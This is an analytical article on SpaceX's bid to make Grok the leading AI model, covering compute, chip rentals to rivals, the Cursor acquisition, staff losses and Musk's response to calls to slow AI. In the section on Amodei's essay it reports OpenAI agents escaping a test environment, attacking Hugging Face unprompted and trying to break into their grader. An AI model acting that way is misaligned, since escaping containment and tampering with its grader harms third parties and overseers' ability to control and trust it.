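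Money is a bigger doubt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects of all kinds in the third quarter and expected to spend $35 to $40 billion in the fourth. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) cites analysts who expected capital spending of about $197 billion in 2028, which would buy less than 4 gigawatts even if SpaceX spent nothing on rockets. SemiAnalysis expects credit from Nvidia and very high rents to cover the shortfall. That could work, but only if rents stay high while SpaceX and its competitors add large numbers of new chips to the market.

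The plan for 2027 has little bearing on Musk's prediction. To sell a leading model by 24 March, SpaceX has to pretrain it, put it through reinforcement learning and test it. Chips that come online after January will probably be too late for pretraining, so capacity at the end of 2026 matters most. To reach even 2.5 gigawatts by then, SpaceX had to add 0.8 gigawatts in a little over two months. It had added 0.3 between the end of June and the October call. Musk said SpaceX would bring about 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips online each month for the rest of the year, which would be enough to reach 2.5 gigawatts.

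Computers in orbit are even further off. In January SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites designed as data centres. Fortune (2026) listed obstacles including radiation, the difficulty of sending huge amounts of data to the ground, and a Starship rocket that was still in development. SpaceX's prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date, according to TechCrunch, but in August Musk said the first of these satellites, called Starmind, would fly in 2027. Each is essentially one 72-chip rack, so carrying 100,000 chips would take about 1,400 satellites. Because they would also have to exchange results across open space, they are poorly suited to training a large model, though better suited to answering users' requests.

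### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

Most figures for SpaceX's rivals describe contracts that will take years to fill, so they don't show who had the most compute in September. OpenAI signed a $250 billion agreement with Microsoft in October 2025, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate at about 7 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is about 1 gigawatt, judging by a comparison in an article by Knuhtsen and colleagues, who expected Colossus 2 to grow by nearly twice that in just under a year.

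For Anthropic, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that the company's computing could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. A typical efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If all of Anthropic's electricity came from such plants, its average draw would be:

32,000,000 ÷ 0.4 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9,100 megawatts

This figure is crude, because wind, solar or nuclear power would raise it and dirtier plants would lower it. But Anthropic, which uses some compute owned by SpaceX, also seems to be heading for something near 10 gigawatts, perhaps a year after SpaceX hopes to get there.

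### The contracts with rivals

SpaceX rents much of its computing capacity to other AI companies, including the one Musk called the leader in July. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX AI Revenue Could Overtake Starlink* (2026) describes the terms for Anthropic and Google, and Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026) describes those for Reflection AI, a start-up that makes open models.

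| Customer | What it rents | Payment per month | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 chips, and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 chips | $920 million, from October 2026 | June 2029 |
| Reflection AI | GB300 chips | $150 million, from July 2026 | End of 2029, if it pays the full $6.3 billion |

The chip count for Colossus 1 comes from Star-Telegram's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, according to Scott (2026) in *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord*. In July SpaceX signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over the six months from October, a period that ends around Musk's deadline for taking first place.

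The agreements could end well before their stated end dates. After the first three months, Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe similar terms for Google. If SpaceX had given Anthropic notice on the day of Musk's prediction, it would have had Colossus 1 back on 23 December. But in July, when an X user suggested that Musk could kill Anthropic by cutting off its compute, he replied that he would never do so "in a way that hurt them badly".

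Taking Colossus 1 back might not have helped Grok much, because SpaceX had already found it hard to train models there. SpaceX gives up more by renting out its newer chips. Reflection AI rents the same type that SpaceXAI used for Grok 4.5, and Google's 110,000 chips are more than the "tens of thousands" that trained that model.

### How much is left for Grok?

SpaceX doesn't publish the split, but the contracts allow a rough estimate. Without Colossus 1, Epoch AI's figures leave about 450,000 chips drawing 990 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts each. Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip. If Reflection AI and the new customers pay the same price for similar chips, the October capacity divides like this:

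| Use | Chips | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Colossus 1 only | 220,000 | 300 |
| Google | 110,000 | 240 |
| Reflection AI | 18,000 | 40 |
| New contracts from July | 134,000 | 290 |
| SpaceX itself | | 830 |
| Total | | 1,700 |

By this estimate, SpaceX would keep 49% of its computing power. Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 would lower that share, and higher prices in the new contracts would raise it, because customers would get fewer chips for the same money. The estimate is close to what SpaceX described on the October call, a flexible split of half for itself and half for customers.

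SpaceX has to use its half both for training and for answering requests from everyone who uses Grok or the AI features in Cursor and X. When an analyst asked in August how much of 2027's capacity Grok's training would need, Musk said the share would fall over time, to "maybe 10%" of the total.

Ten per cent of the October capacity is 170 megawatts, or about 77,000 of the newer chips. Ten per cent of the capacity planned for New Year is 250 to 300 megawatts, or roughly 115,000 to 135,000 chips. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000. So even at the lowest share Musk has mentioned, SpaceX should have enough chips by the end of December for a training run about the size of Astra's, provided it can make them work together and its researchers can spare them from experiments. Ten per cent would have been slightly too little in the autumn, when SpaceX had to train any model that would fulfil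 the matching claim. But Musk was describing a future share, and the share in the autumn was probably higher.

### Is SpaceX paying for the race or leaving it?

Some people have concluded from the contracts that Musk is giving up on Grok. In May, Dessai, a commentator quoted in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, suggested that the race to develop models "might already be over" and that the real business was elsewhere. Another commentator, Johnson, said in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) that SpaceX had capacity to rent out only because Grok had failed to impress. He thought renting was a worse long-term business than owning a great model.

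The Next Web reported that SpaceX's AI income in the second quarter came almost entirely from renting out chips, and that one customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of the company's total revenue. In the third quarter the AI division took in $7.56 billion, more than Starlink. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the division's third-quarter revenue.

But Johnson's point about the better business is also a reason for SpaceX to keep competing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that SpaceX can charge $30 to $50 billion a year for a gigawatt, several times the usual price, because hardly anyone else can supply that much as quickly, and that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt by selling the output of its models. A SpaceX model as popular as Claude would therefore earn at least twice as much per chip as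 renting to the best-paying tenant. SpaceX rents out chips because Grok doesn't yet have enough customers to keep them busy, and a better Grok would attract more.

The rent also pays for a good part of the expansion. With the July contracts, the four sources of rent total about $3.4 billion a month, or $10.3 billion a quarter, which is roughly half of SpaceX's total capital spending in the third quarter. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in August that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year.

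So SpaceX seems to be renting out chips to fund its AI work rather than to withdraw from the competition. But it is giving up chips now in return for money that will buy more later, which is a good trade over three years and a poor one for a company that wants to lead within six months.

### Does more compute buy a better model?

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence" in difficult reasoning and agent tasks, according to an excerpt the company published. There is some truth in this, since more compute allows a larger model, a longer training run and more thinking time per answer. But SpaceX sells compute, so it has an incentive to make this claim.

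Ample computing power did not keep Musk's own company close to the frontier. In 2025 it had what SemiAnalysis called the largest fully operational AI training cluster, and by December it was training Grok on 230,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Yet Grok went from two months behind the frontier in July 2025 to nine months behind in April 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disputed SpaceX's case in December 2026, writing that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in AI capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips can do that in about 12 days, and SpaceX has had that many chips for a long time. If Kaplan is right, a shortage of compute for the final training run can't explain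 why Grok was behind Claude.

Kaplan also has an interest, because Anthropic rents much of its compute from competitors and would like people to believe that its lead comes from ideas those competitors can't buy. Independent work partly supports him. METR didn't attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in compute. Epoch AI's estimate that development costs fall threefold each year also implies that methods and data play a large role, though it doesn't show that they matter more than compute.

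Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with the rest of his argument. The experiments that lead to better algorithms can use far more chips than the final training run. In Cotra's model, doubling the compute for these experiments lets researchers find improvements about 1.4 times as fast. SpaceX could get that speedup by moving chips from tenants to its own researchers, but the benefit would take time to show up in a model, and the company would have less money for later expansion.

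Extra compute can also make up for older methods, at a price. Suppose SpaceX's methods are seven months behind the leaders', which is about how far Grok 4.6 trailed the frontier in August. If methods become three times as efficient each year, SpaceX needs this many times as much compute to train an equally good model:

3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9

Cotra calculates that algorithms must now be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to have doubled. If they are, the figure rises to between 3.6 and 6.8. A model like Astra would then take between 190,000 and 680,000 chips of the kind OpenAI used, all in one training run. With that many chips, SpaceX could catch up through compute alone, and with still more it could lead, but the 115,000 to 135,000 chips in a 10% share at New Year would not be enough.

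SpaceX is building a cluster of the right size. Musk said on the October call that it would have 440,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, all for training. He said it would help a great deal in giving Grok a chance of being a top model, or at least a very competitive one. He expected SpaceX to switch it on at the end of the second quarter of 2027, about three months after his deadline for SpaceX to take the lead.

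## What do data and staff add to SpaceX's chances, or take away?

Until its new training cluster is ready, SpaceX needs better data or better research to get more out of the chips it has. In 2026 it gained a great deal of data by buying the coding company Cursor, but it lost all of Musk's xAI co-founders.

### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software, with an AI assistant that suggests code and can carry out whole tasks. Its maker, the San Francisco start-up Anysphere, launched the assistant in 2023. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX announced in April that it could either buy the start-up for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it. The companies signed a merger agreement on 16 June, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Acquire Cursor Maker Anysphere in $60 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and Advisor Perspectives'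 *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) dates the completion to 14 August. SpaceX paid in shares, so the purchase didn't use up the cash it had just raised for data centres.

The optimistic reading is that the Cursor deal gave each company something it lacked. SpaceX got records of programmers at work, and Cursor got access to chips. When the deal closed, Cursor told customers it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", as quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

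In *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, Peers took the April announcement as a bad sign. He argued that Musk was considering the purchase mainly because xAI couldn't catch up in coding by itself, and that Cursor was also under pressure from Anthropic and OpenAI. He was probably right about Musk's motive, but a company that is weak in coding also has the most to gain from buying a good coding tool.

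### How a programmer's work becomes training data

Cursor gets a labelled example of good or bad code every time a programmer accepts, rejects or rewrites a suggestion, as the research firm Sacra explains in *Cursor provides xAI developer edit dataset*. Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to fix an invoicing program that charges some customers twice. The record can include the request, the files Cursor opened, the change it proposed and the test results. If the programmer rewrites half the proposal, the record also includes a correction by someone who knows what the program is for. Public code often includes only the finished version.

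Engineers can feed such records to a model as text. To predict the next token, the model has to predict what a programmer or an assistant would do next. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering existing software and developers' exchanges with AI agents, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

Real programming work can also suggest tasks for reinforcement learning. An engineer could give the model the unrepaired invoicing program, hide the repair, and have the model try to fix the program many times while a computer tests each attempt. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and ways to check the solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built and refined the practice environments. Cursor estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

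The tasks need to be hard, but not too hard. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. For a task that the model solves 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

The model would therefore learn nothing from about 85% of such tasks in that round. Better AI agents let a company build and test suitable tasks faster. They help SpaceX, but they probably help OpenAI and Anthropic more.

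Grok 4.5 was a large improvement on Grok 4.3, but the gain can't all be attributed to Cursor's data. Constellation Research reported that SpaceXAI also removed duplicates from its training data and scored the data for quality. SpaceXAI added research papers and science problems too. It hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without Cursor's data.

Cursor's data also gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, because engineers accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code in the training data. Cursor disclosed the mistake, left that benchmark out of the launch results and removed the code from the data for later models. Grok 4.7's CursorBench score should therefore not have this advantage.

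The sceptics have a stronger argument about future models. Grok 4.5 has already benefited from records that Cursor built up over several years, and later models can only add new records or make better use of the old ones. Cursor's archive may therefore explain a jump in Grok's ability last summer without being a reason to expect another by March.

### What SpaceX loses without OpenAI

The supply of new records depends partly on which models programmers can use in Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. Cursor would also not get future models, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that Twitter broke a contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

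According to the research firm IDC, OpenAI's concern was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. But sessions with Astra would have produced many examples of a leading model writing, checking and repairing code, and these could have been valuable for training Grok.

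Some programmers may now move to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and Cursor would lose their feedback. Others may switch to Grok. Their Grok sessions could be more useful to SpaceX than their old sessions with OpenAI's models, because engineers need to see Grok's mistakes to correct them. IDC thought the industry underestimated Grok 4.6 and reported meaningful adoption among Cursor's users, though it gave no figures. Cursor's subscriptions include a lot of Grok use, so some of those users may have chosen it for the price.

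Cursor still relies on Claude, which is supplied by Anthropic, one of the companies Musk wants to overtake. Anthropic restricted another coding tool, Windsurf, when OpenAI tried to buy it. IDC suggested that Anthropic treats Cursor differently because Anthropic needs SpaceX's chips.

### Can rocket engineering make Grok more intelligent?

SpaceX also has data its rivals can't buy. At a staff meeting that the company posted on X on 11 August, Musk said it would train Grok on the "sum total" of SpaceX's information, including its employees' work. *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told staff they would effectively be the AI's parents. SpaceX hasn't said in detail which information it will use or how it will handle employees' data.

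SpaceX's engineering data could help in electrical engineering, where Grok 4.7 already beat Fable 5.1. A company that designs rockets and satellites has records of what a circuit had to do, how engineers designed it, and why the first version failed. Textbooks rarely include the failures. Engineers can also test many designs in a simulator or on a workbench, which provides a reliable way to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

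Grok's recent progress doesn't clearly show this effect, though. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, its score rose by 11 points in electrical engineering, but also by more than 17 points on Terminal-Bench and 8.2 in clinical reasoning, where rocket designs are presumably of little use. The larger base model and longer training could explain all three gains.

The amount of text is also modest by the standards of pretraining. If 10,000 engineers each wrote 2,000 words on 250 days a year for 20 years, they would produce:

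10,000 × 2,000 × 250 × 20 = 100 billion words

That is roughly 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of a training set of 20 trillion. These numbers are invented, and good data can matter far more to a model than its share of the total. SpaceX also has test measurements and drawings, but it has a reason to keep its most valuable designs out of the training set, because a model can sometimes repeat its training data to customers.

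Some skills Grok learned from engineers, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking a result against a measurement, would carry over to other work, but knowledge of a particular valve would not. None of the nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index is about engineering hardware, so SpaceX could build the best AI for engineers and gain very little in the ranking.

Recording how employees use their computers might help more widely. In April Meta began capturing its employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to teach AI agents to do office work. This kind of data is directly relevant to computer use, the skill Astra is best known for. But about 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme, and Hong doesn't report that SpaceX plans to go that far.

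### Who is left to build Grok?

All eleven co-founders Musk recruited for xAI had left by the end of March 2026, three of them before the year began. AI Directory's *Most xAI original co-founders have left since 2023* (2026) lists the departures of Greg Yang in January, Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu and Toby Pohlen in February, and Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang in March. The last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led the pretraining team, and Ross Nordeen, a close aide to Musk, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

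On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) linked the post to the series of exits. Executives from SpaceX and Tesla assessed xAI's remaining staff and dismissed those they judged inadequate.

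More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok also left in the months after SpaceX took over in February. The Information reported that some resigned and the company laid off or fired others. The losses affected teams working on coding, voice features and the infrastructure for new frontier models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026).

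Losing the head of pretraining could be especially harmful, because a good part of that job is judgement that nobody writes down. If a model suddenly gets worse in the middle of a long run, someone has to decide whether to wait or go back to an earlier copy, and a wrong decision can waste weeks. But SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, with its new and larger base model, about six months after Kroiss left, so whoever replaced him could evidently complete a large run.

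Banks (2026), in *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack*, was optimistic. He argued in August that SpaceX's assets other than its model matter more than its AI laboratory's founders did, because the laboratory lost all of them in March and still drew level with OpenAI five months later. The recovery was real, but Banks relied on Grok 4.6's tie with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok was much further behind on later, harder tests.

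The AI researcher Devendra Chaplot joined SpaceX in March, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor mattered more because it brought in a team of more than 300 people who had already trained their own coding models. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, is now chief product officer of SpaceX's AI division.

Musk spoke to Cursor's staff in mid-August, less than six weeks before he predicted that SpaceX would take first place. According to Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'*, which relays a report based on five anonymous insiders, he told the staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. According to the same report, 45 people had left Cursor since April, but the company had hired more than that.

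SpaceX's AI staff is probably still much smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI employs about 4,500 people, while xAI had just over 1,200 in 2025, before the departures and the purchase of Cursor. These figures cover all kinds of jobs, so they are a poor guide to the number of researchers. If OpenAI has three times as many researchers as SpaceX and the same computing power for experiments, Cotra's simple model implies that OpenAI finds improvements about 1.7 times as fast, since √3 ≈ 1.7.

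A smaller company can make up for some of this by doing fewer things. In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The Chinese technology site TMTPost, in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, reported that the division was now concentrating on coding tools and its agent, Grok Bot. That focus makes sense if SpaceX wants to lead the Intelligence Index, which doesn't test image or video generation.

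The mood inside the company is harder to judge. Two months after his forecast, Musk reportedly renamed the SpaceX AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). He may have meant it as a joke or a goad, but it doesn't suggest that he was happy with the team's progress.

### Customers as a source of feedback and money

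Customers show a company where its models fail, and their payments help fund the next ones. In the spring, SpaceX was short of feedback even from its own staff. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that xAI employees who used AI to write code often chose Claude. Cursor gives Grok access to many professional programmers, who are more likely than casual chatbot users to notice subtle errors.

Programmers' feedback has limits, though. Grok 4.7 takes an average of 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1, according to Cursor. If a programmer rejects the result of a job that long, the rejection doesn't show which step went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI can also learn from programmers in much the same way through their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

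Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* estimated that Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million at the end of 2024 to $4 billion in May 2026. That is a growth rate of about 13-fold a year, faster than the tenfold growth Todd calculated for Anthropic, though from a much smaller base. Republic World's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Anysphere In $60 Billion Deal* gave a figure of $2.6 billion, but that covered only business customers.

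Sacra put xAI's annualised revenue at $3.2 to $3.8 billion, which brought the total for xAI and Cursor to about $7.5 billion. Anthropic's agreement to rent chips from SpaceX costs it about twice that, $15 billion a year at the full rate. Investors' money may cover part of the rent, so it isn't a measure of Anthropic's sales, but Anthropic can afford to pay this one supplier that much.

SpaceX's AI division took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but Gerut noted that this includes chip rentals and X as well as Grok. If Anthropic and Reflection AI paid their full rental rates, they account for about $4.2 billion, which leaves $3.4 billion for everything else. At the revenue rates Sacra estimated, xAI would have earned about $0.9 billion in the quarter, and Cursor about $0.5 billion in the seven weeks after SpaceX bought it. The other $2 billion could have come from a sharp rise in Grok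 and Cursor sales since the spring, or from more rental income than SpaceX's known contracts suggest.

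## How does the prediction fit with Musk's support for slowing AI down?

On 12 September, responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Musk publicly agreed that AI companies should slow down. Twelve days later, he wrote that SpaceX would keep accelerating. On the evening of the prediction, he dined at the White House with the president, who wants American AI companies to go faster.

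### What did Musk agree to?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to control the systems. Second, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

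His plan had three parts:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The other two parts need agreement between companies or governments. Amodei added that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm the result, rather than halting training.

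OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk's full reply was "Dario is right," according to Brewster (2026) in *'Dario is right'*. Musk set no conditions but made no promises on SpaceX's behalf.

All three were under some pressure to respond. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

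### The dinner and what came of the talks

The White House event on 24 September was a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Forbes Italia listed Musk, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the guests, along with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

The serious discussion of AI took place before the state dinner. Wang (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders* that both presidents mentioned AI in their opening remarks. The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026) listed AI regulation, tariffs and security among the subjects of the wider talks. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the fear that it could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*,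 2026). The toasts quoted in NPR's *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (2026) were about friendship and national ambition.

The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also established a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and the White House expected the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could help if something like the Hugging Face attack crossed a border, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

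Amodei wasn't at the dinner. The Taiwanese news site SETN suggested several reasons in *AI大佬齊聚川習國宴！* (2026). He had publicly warned about Chinese AI, which angered Beijing, and he disagreed with Trump about how to develop the technology. Anthropic had also been in a legal dispute with the American military after refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

After Amodei's exclusion, Axios reported on 27 September that he would have his own White House dinner with Trump, a sign of improving relations. The two had met by the next day, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic CEO Meets With Trump After Missing State Dinner* (2026).

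Musk, Amodei and Brockman all attended another White House meeting on 29 September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). At the meeting, SpaceX's AI division, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The White House was considering making it binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

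Within five days of the prediction, Musk's company had formally accepted an accord close to the first part of Amodei's plan. The accord's outside evaluators may have much less access than Amodei proposed, and Basu summed up its terms as the companies pressing ahead while policing themselves. The accord would not stop SpaceX from trying to lead by March.

### Trump's case for speed

Trump describes AI as a race against China and has called for faster development despite the warnings. The day after Amodei's essay came out, The Times of Israel reported Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. At the end of September he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. He has also said that communities opposing data centres want to stay backward and poor.

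The argument about China has some force. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese companies will eventually be in front, and the world may get the same dangerous systems from developers over whom Washington has less influence. In June Musk guessed that a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, seven to nine months after Fable 5 itself. Suppose the true lead is eight months. If American companies stopped improving their models altogether, China would catch up in eight months. If they continued at half speed while Chinese companies kept to their old speed, the lead would last twice as long:

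8 ÷ (1 − ½) = 16 months

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on safety. On these figures, the American companies could get part of that time by slowing down on their own, but they would use up most or all of their lead. That is a good reason to negotiate with China, as Amodei proposed and as Trump had just begun to do in a small way, but a weaker reason to reject any slowdown.

Amodei accepts part of Trump's case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that stopping or pausing development would be infeasible and undesirable. He supports restricting exports to China while the United States seeks China's cooperation on safety. He and Trump disagree mainly about how much the United States can safely slow down, and who should make sure that companies use the extra time well.

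### Did Musk contradict himself?

The prediction appears to conflict with Musk's support for slowing AI down. Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly, and Musk said Amodei was right. Less than two weeks later, Musk said that SpaceX would take first place if it kept accelerating, and that it would do so.

The contradiction is much weaker for the forecast that SpaceX will match Fable or GPT-6. Amodei wants to pace the frontier, and a company that is behind can improve quickly without advancing it. If SpaceX had matched GPT-6 Astra by December, the world's most capable model would have been no more capable than before.

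Even so, catching up has its own dangers. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected computers is dangerous even if other companies already have one, and each additional company with such a model could make a mistake. A close competitor also gives the leading companies a reason to hurry.

Taking first place is harder to reconcile with slowing frontier AI development, because SpaceX would have to advance the frontier itself to lead. Musk could say that he would do this slowly and carefully, but his post was about speed.

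One defence is that a slowdown has to bind every company. A person can support a lower speed limit and still drive at the current one until the law changes. Amodei's plan also calls for companies to agree on limits to how fast they develop AI. He warned that some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. By this reasoning, Musk was saying what he thinks all the companies should do, and then forecasting what SpaceX would do in the meantime.

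This is a good defence of Musk's decision not to slow down alone. A binding slowdown would probably prevent the acceleration on which his forecast depends, so he must have thought it fairly unlikely that one would reach SpaceX before March. However, a company can carry out part of Amodei's plan alone by admitting evaluators, which would slow it down very little. Altman promised to do this in the same post in which he agreed with Amodei, and Musk could have added the same promise to his three words.

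Another defence is that a company far behind has no influence over its rivals. If SpaceX had slowed down alone in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have noticed, and Musk might have lost any chance to change how they behave. Amodei has long made a similar argument for Anthropic. In his November essay, he wrote that a company can raise its rivals' safety standards more easily when it is ahead, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

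But he added that companies that aren't leading also have this influence to some extent. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he wrote, the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. SpaceX could use the same method, and it may have more to gain than most, since eight of Musk's xAI co-founders and dozens of other researchers left this year.

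Musk's experience that month also suggests that a company can be behind in AI and still have a say. Grok was clearly behind Claude, yet Musk was at the state dinner and Amodei wasn't. SpaceX also rents more than 220,000 chips to Anthropic at one site alone, so Musk has some control over how quickly the leader can grow. If he wanted to slow AI down, he could decline to rent Anthropic any more chips.

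Another problem with this defence is that every competitor can use it. The follower says it must speed up to gain influence, and the leader says it can't slow down because the follower is close. Both may be sincere, and the field goes faster. This is why Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also thought it was misleading to compare embedded evaluators to banking supervisors, because banks obey supervisors who are backed by serious government penalties.

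Karpf was writing about Amodei, a week before Musk's prediction, but the argument applies at least as well to Musk. Amodei made a promise that outsiders could check, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. SpaceX has signed an accord with no penalties, and Musk has said publicly that he expects the company to take the lead in AI.

### Would a slowdown help SpaceX?

A company that is behind might support a slowdown because it would gain from one. Whether SpaceX would gain depends on the rule.

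The speeds estimated from Epoch AI's index, 23.5 points a year for SpaceX and 14 for the frontier, give a rough idea. They put SpaceX about 7.2 points behind on the day of Musk's post. If the leaders alone slow to half speed, for example, SpaceX draws level in:

7.2 ÷ (23.5 − 7) ≈ 0.44 years

The table applies the same sum to other rules, as if each had taken effect on 24 September.

| Rule | When SpaceX draws level |
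|---|---|
| No slowdown | Late June 2027 |
| The leaders improve at half speed, SpaceX at full speed | Early March 2027 |
| Every company improves at half speed | End of March 2028 |
| Every company stops | Never |
| No company may go beyond the September frontier | Mid-January 2027, but SpaceX can't go ahead |

A slowdown that applied only to the leaders would bring SpaceX level about three weeks before Musk's deadline. A complete halt would be the worst outcome for SpaceX, because it would preserve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead for as long as it lasted. Halving everyone's speed would be nearly as bad. A temporary ceiling on capability would suit SpaceX very well, since the company could catch up while its rivals waited.

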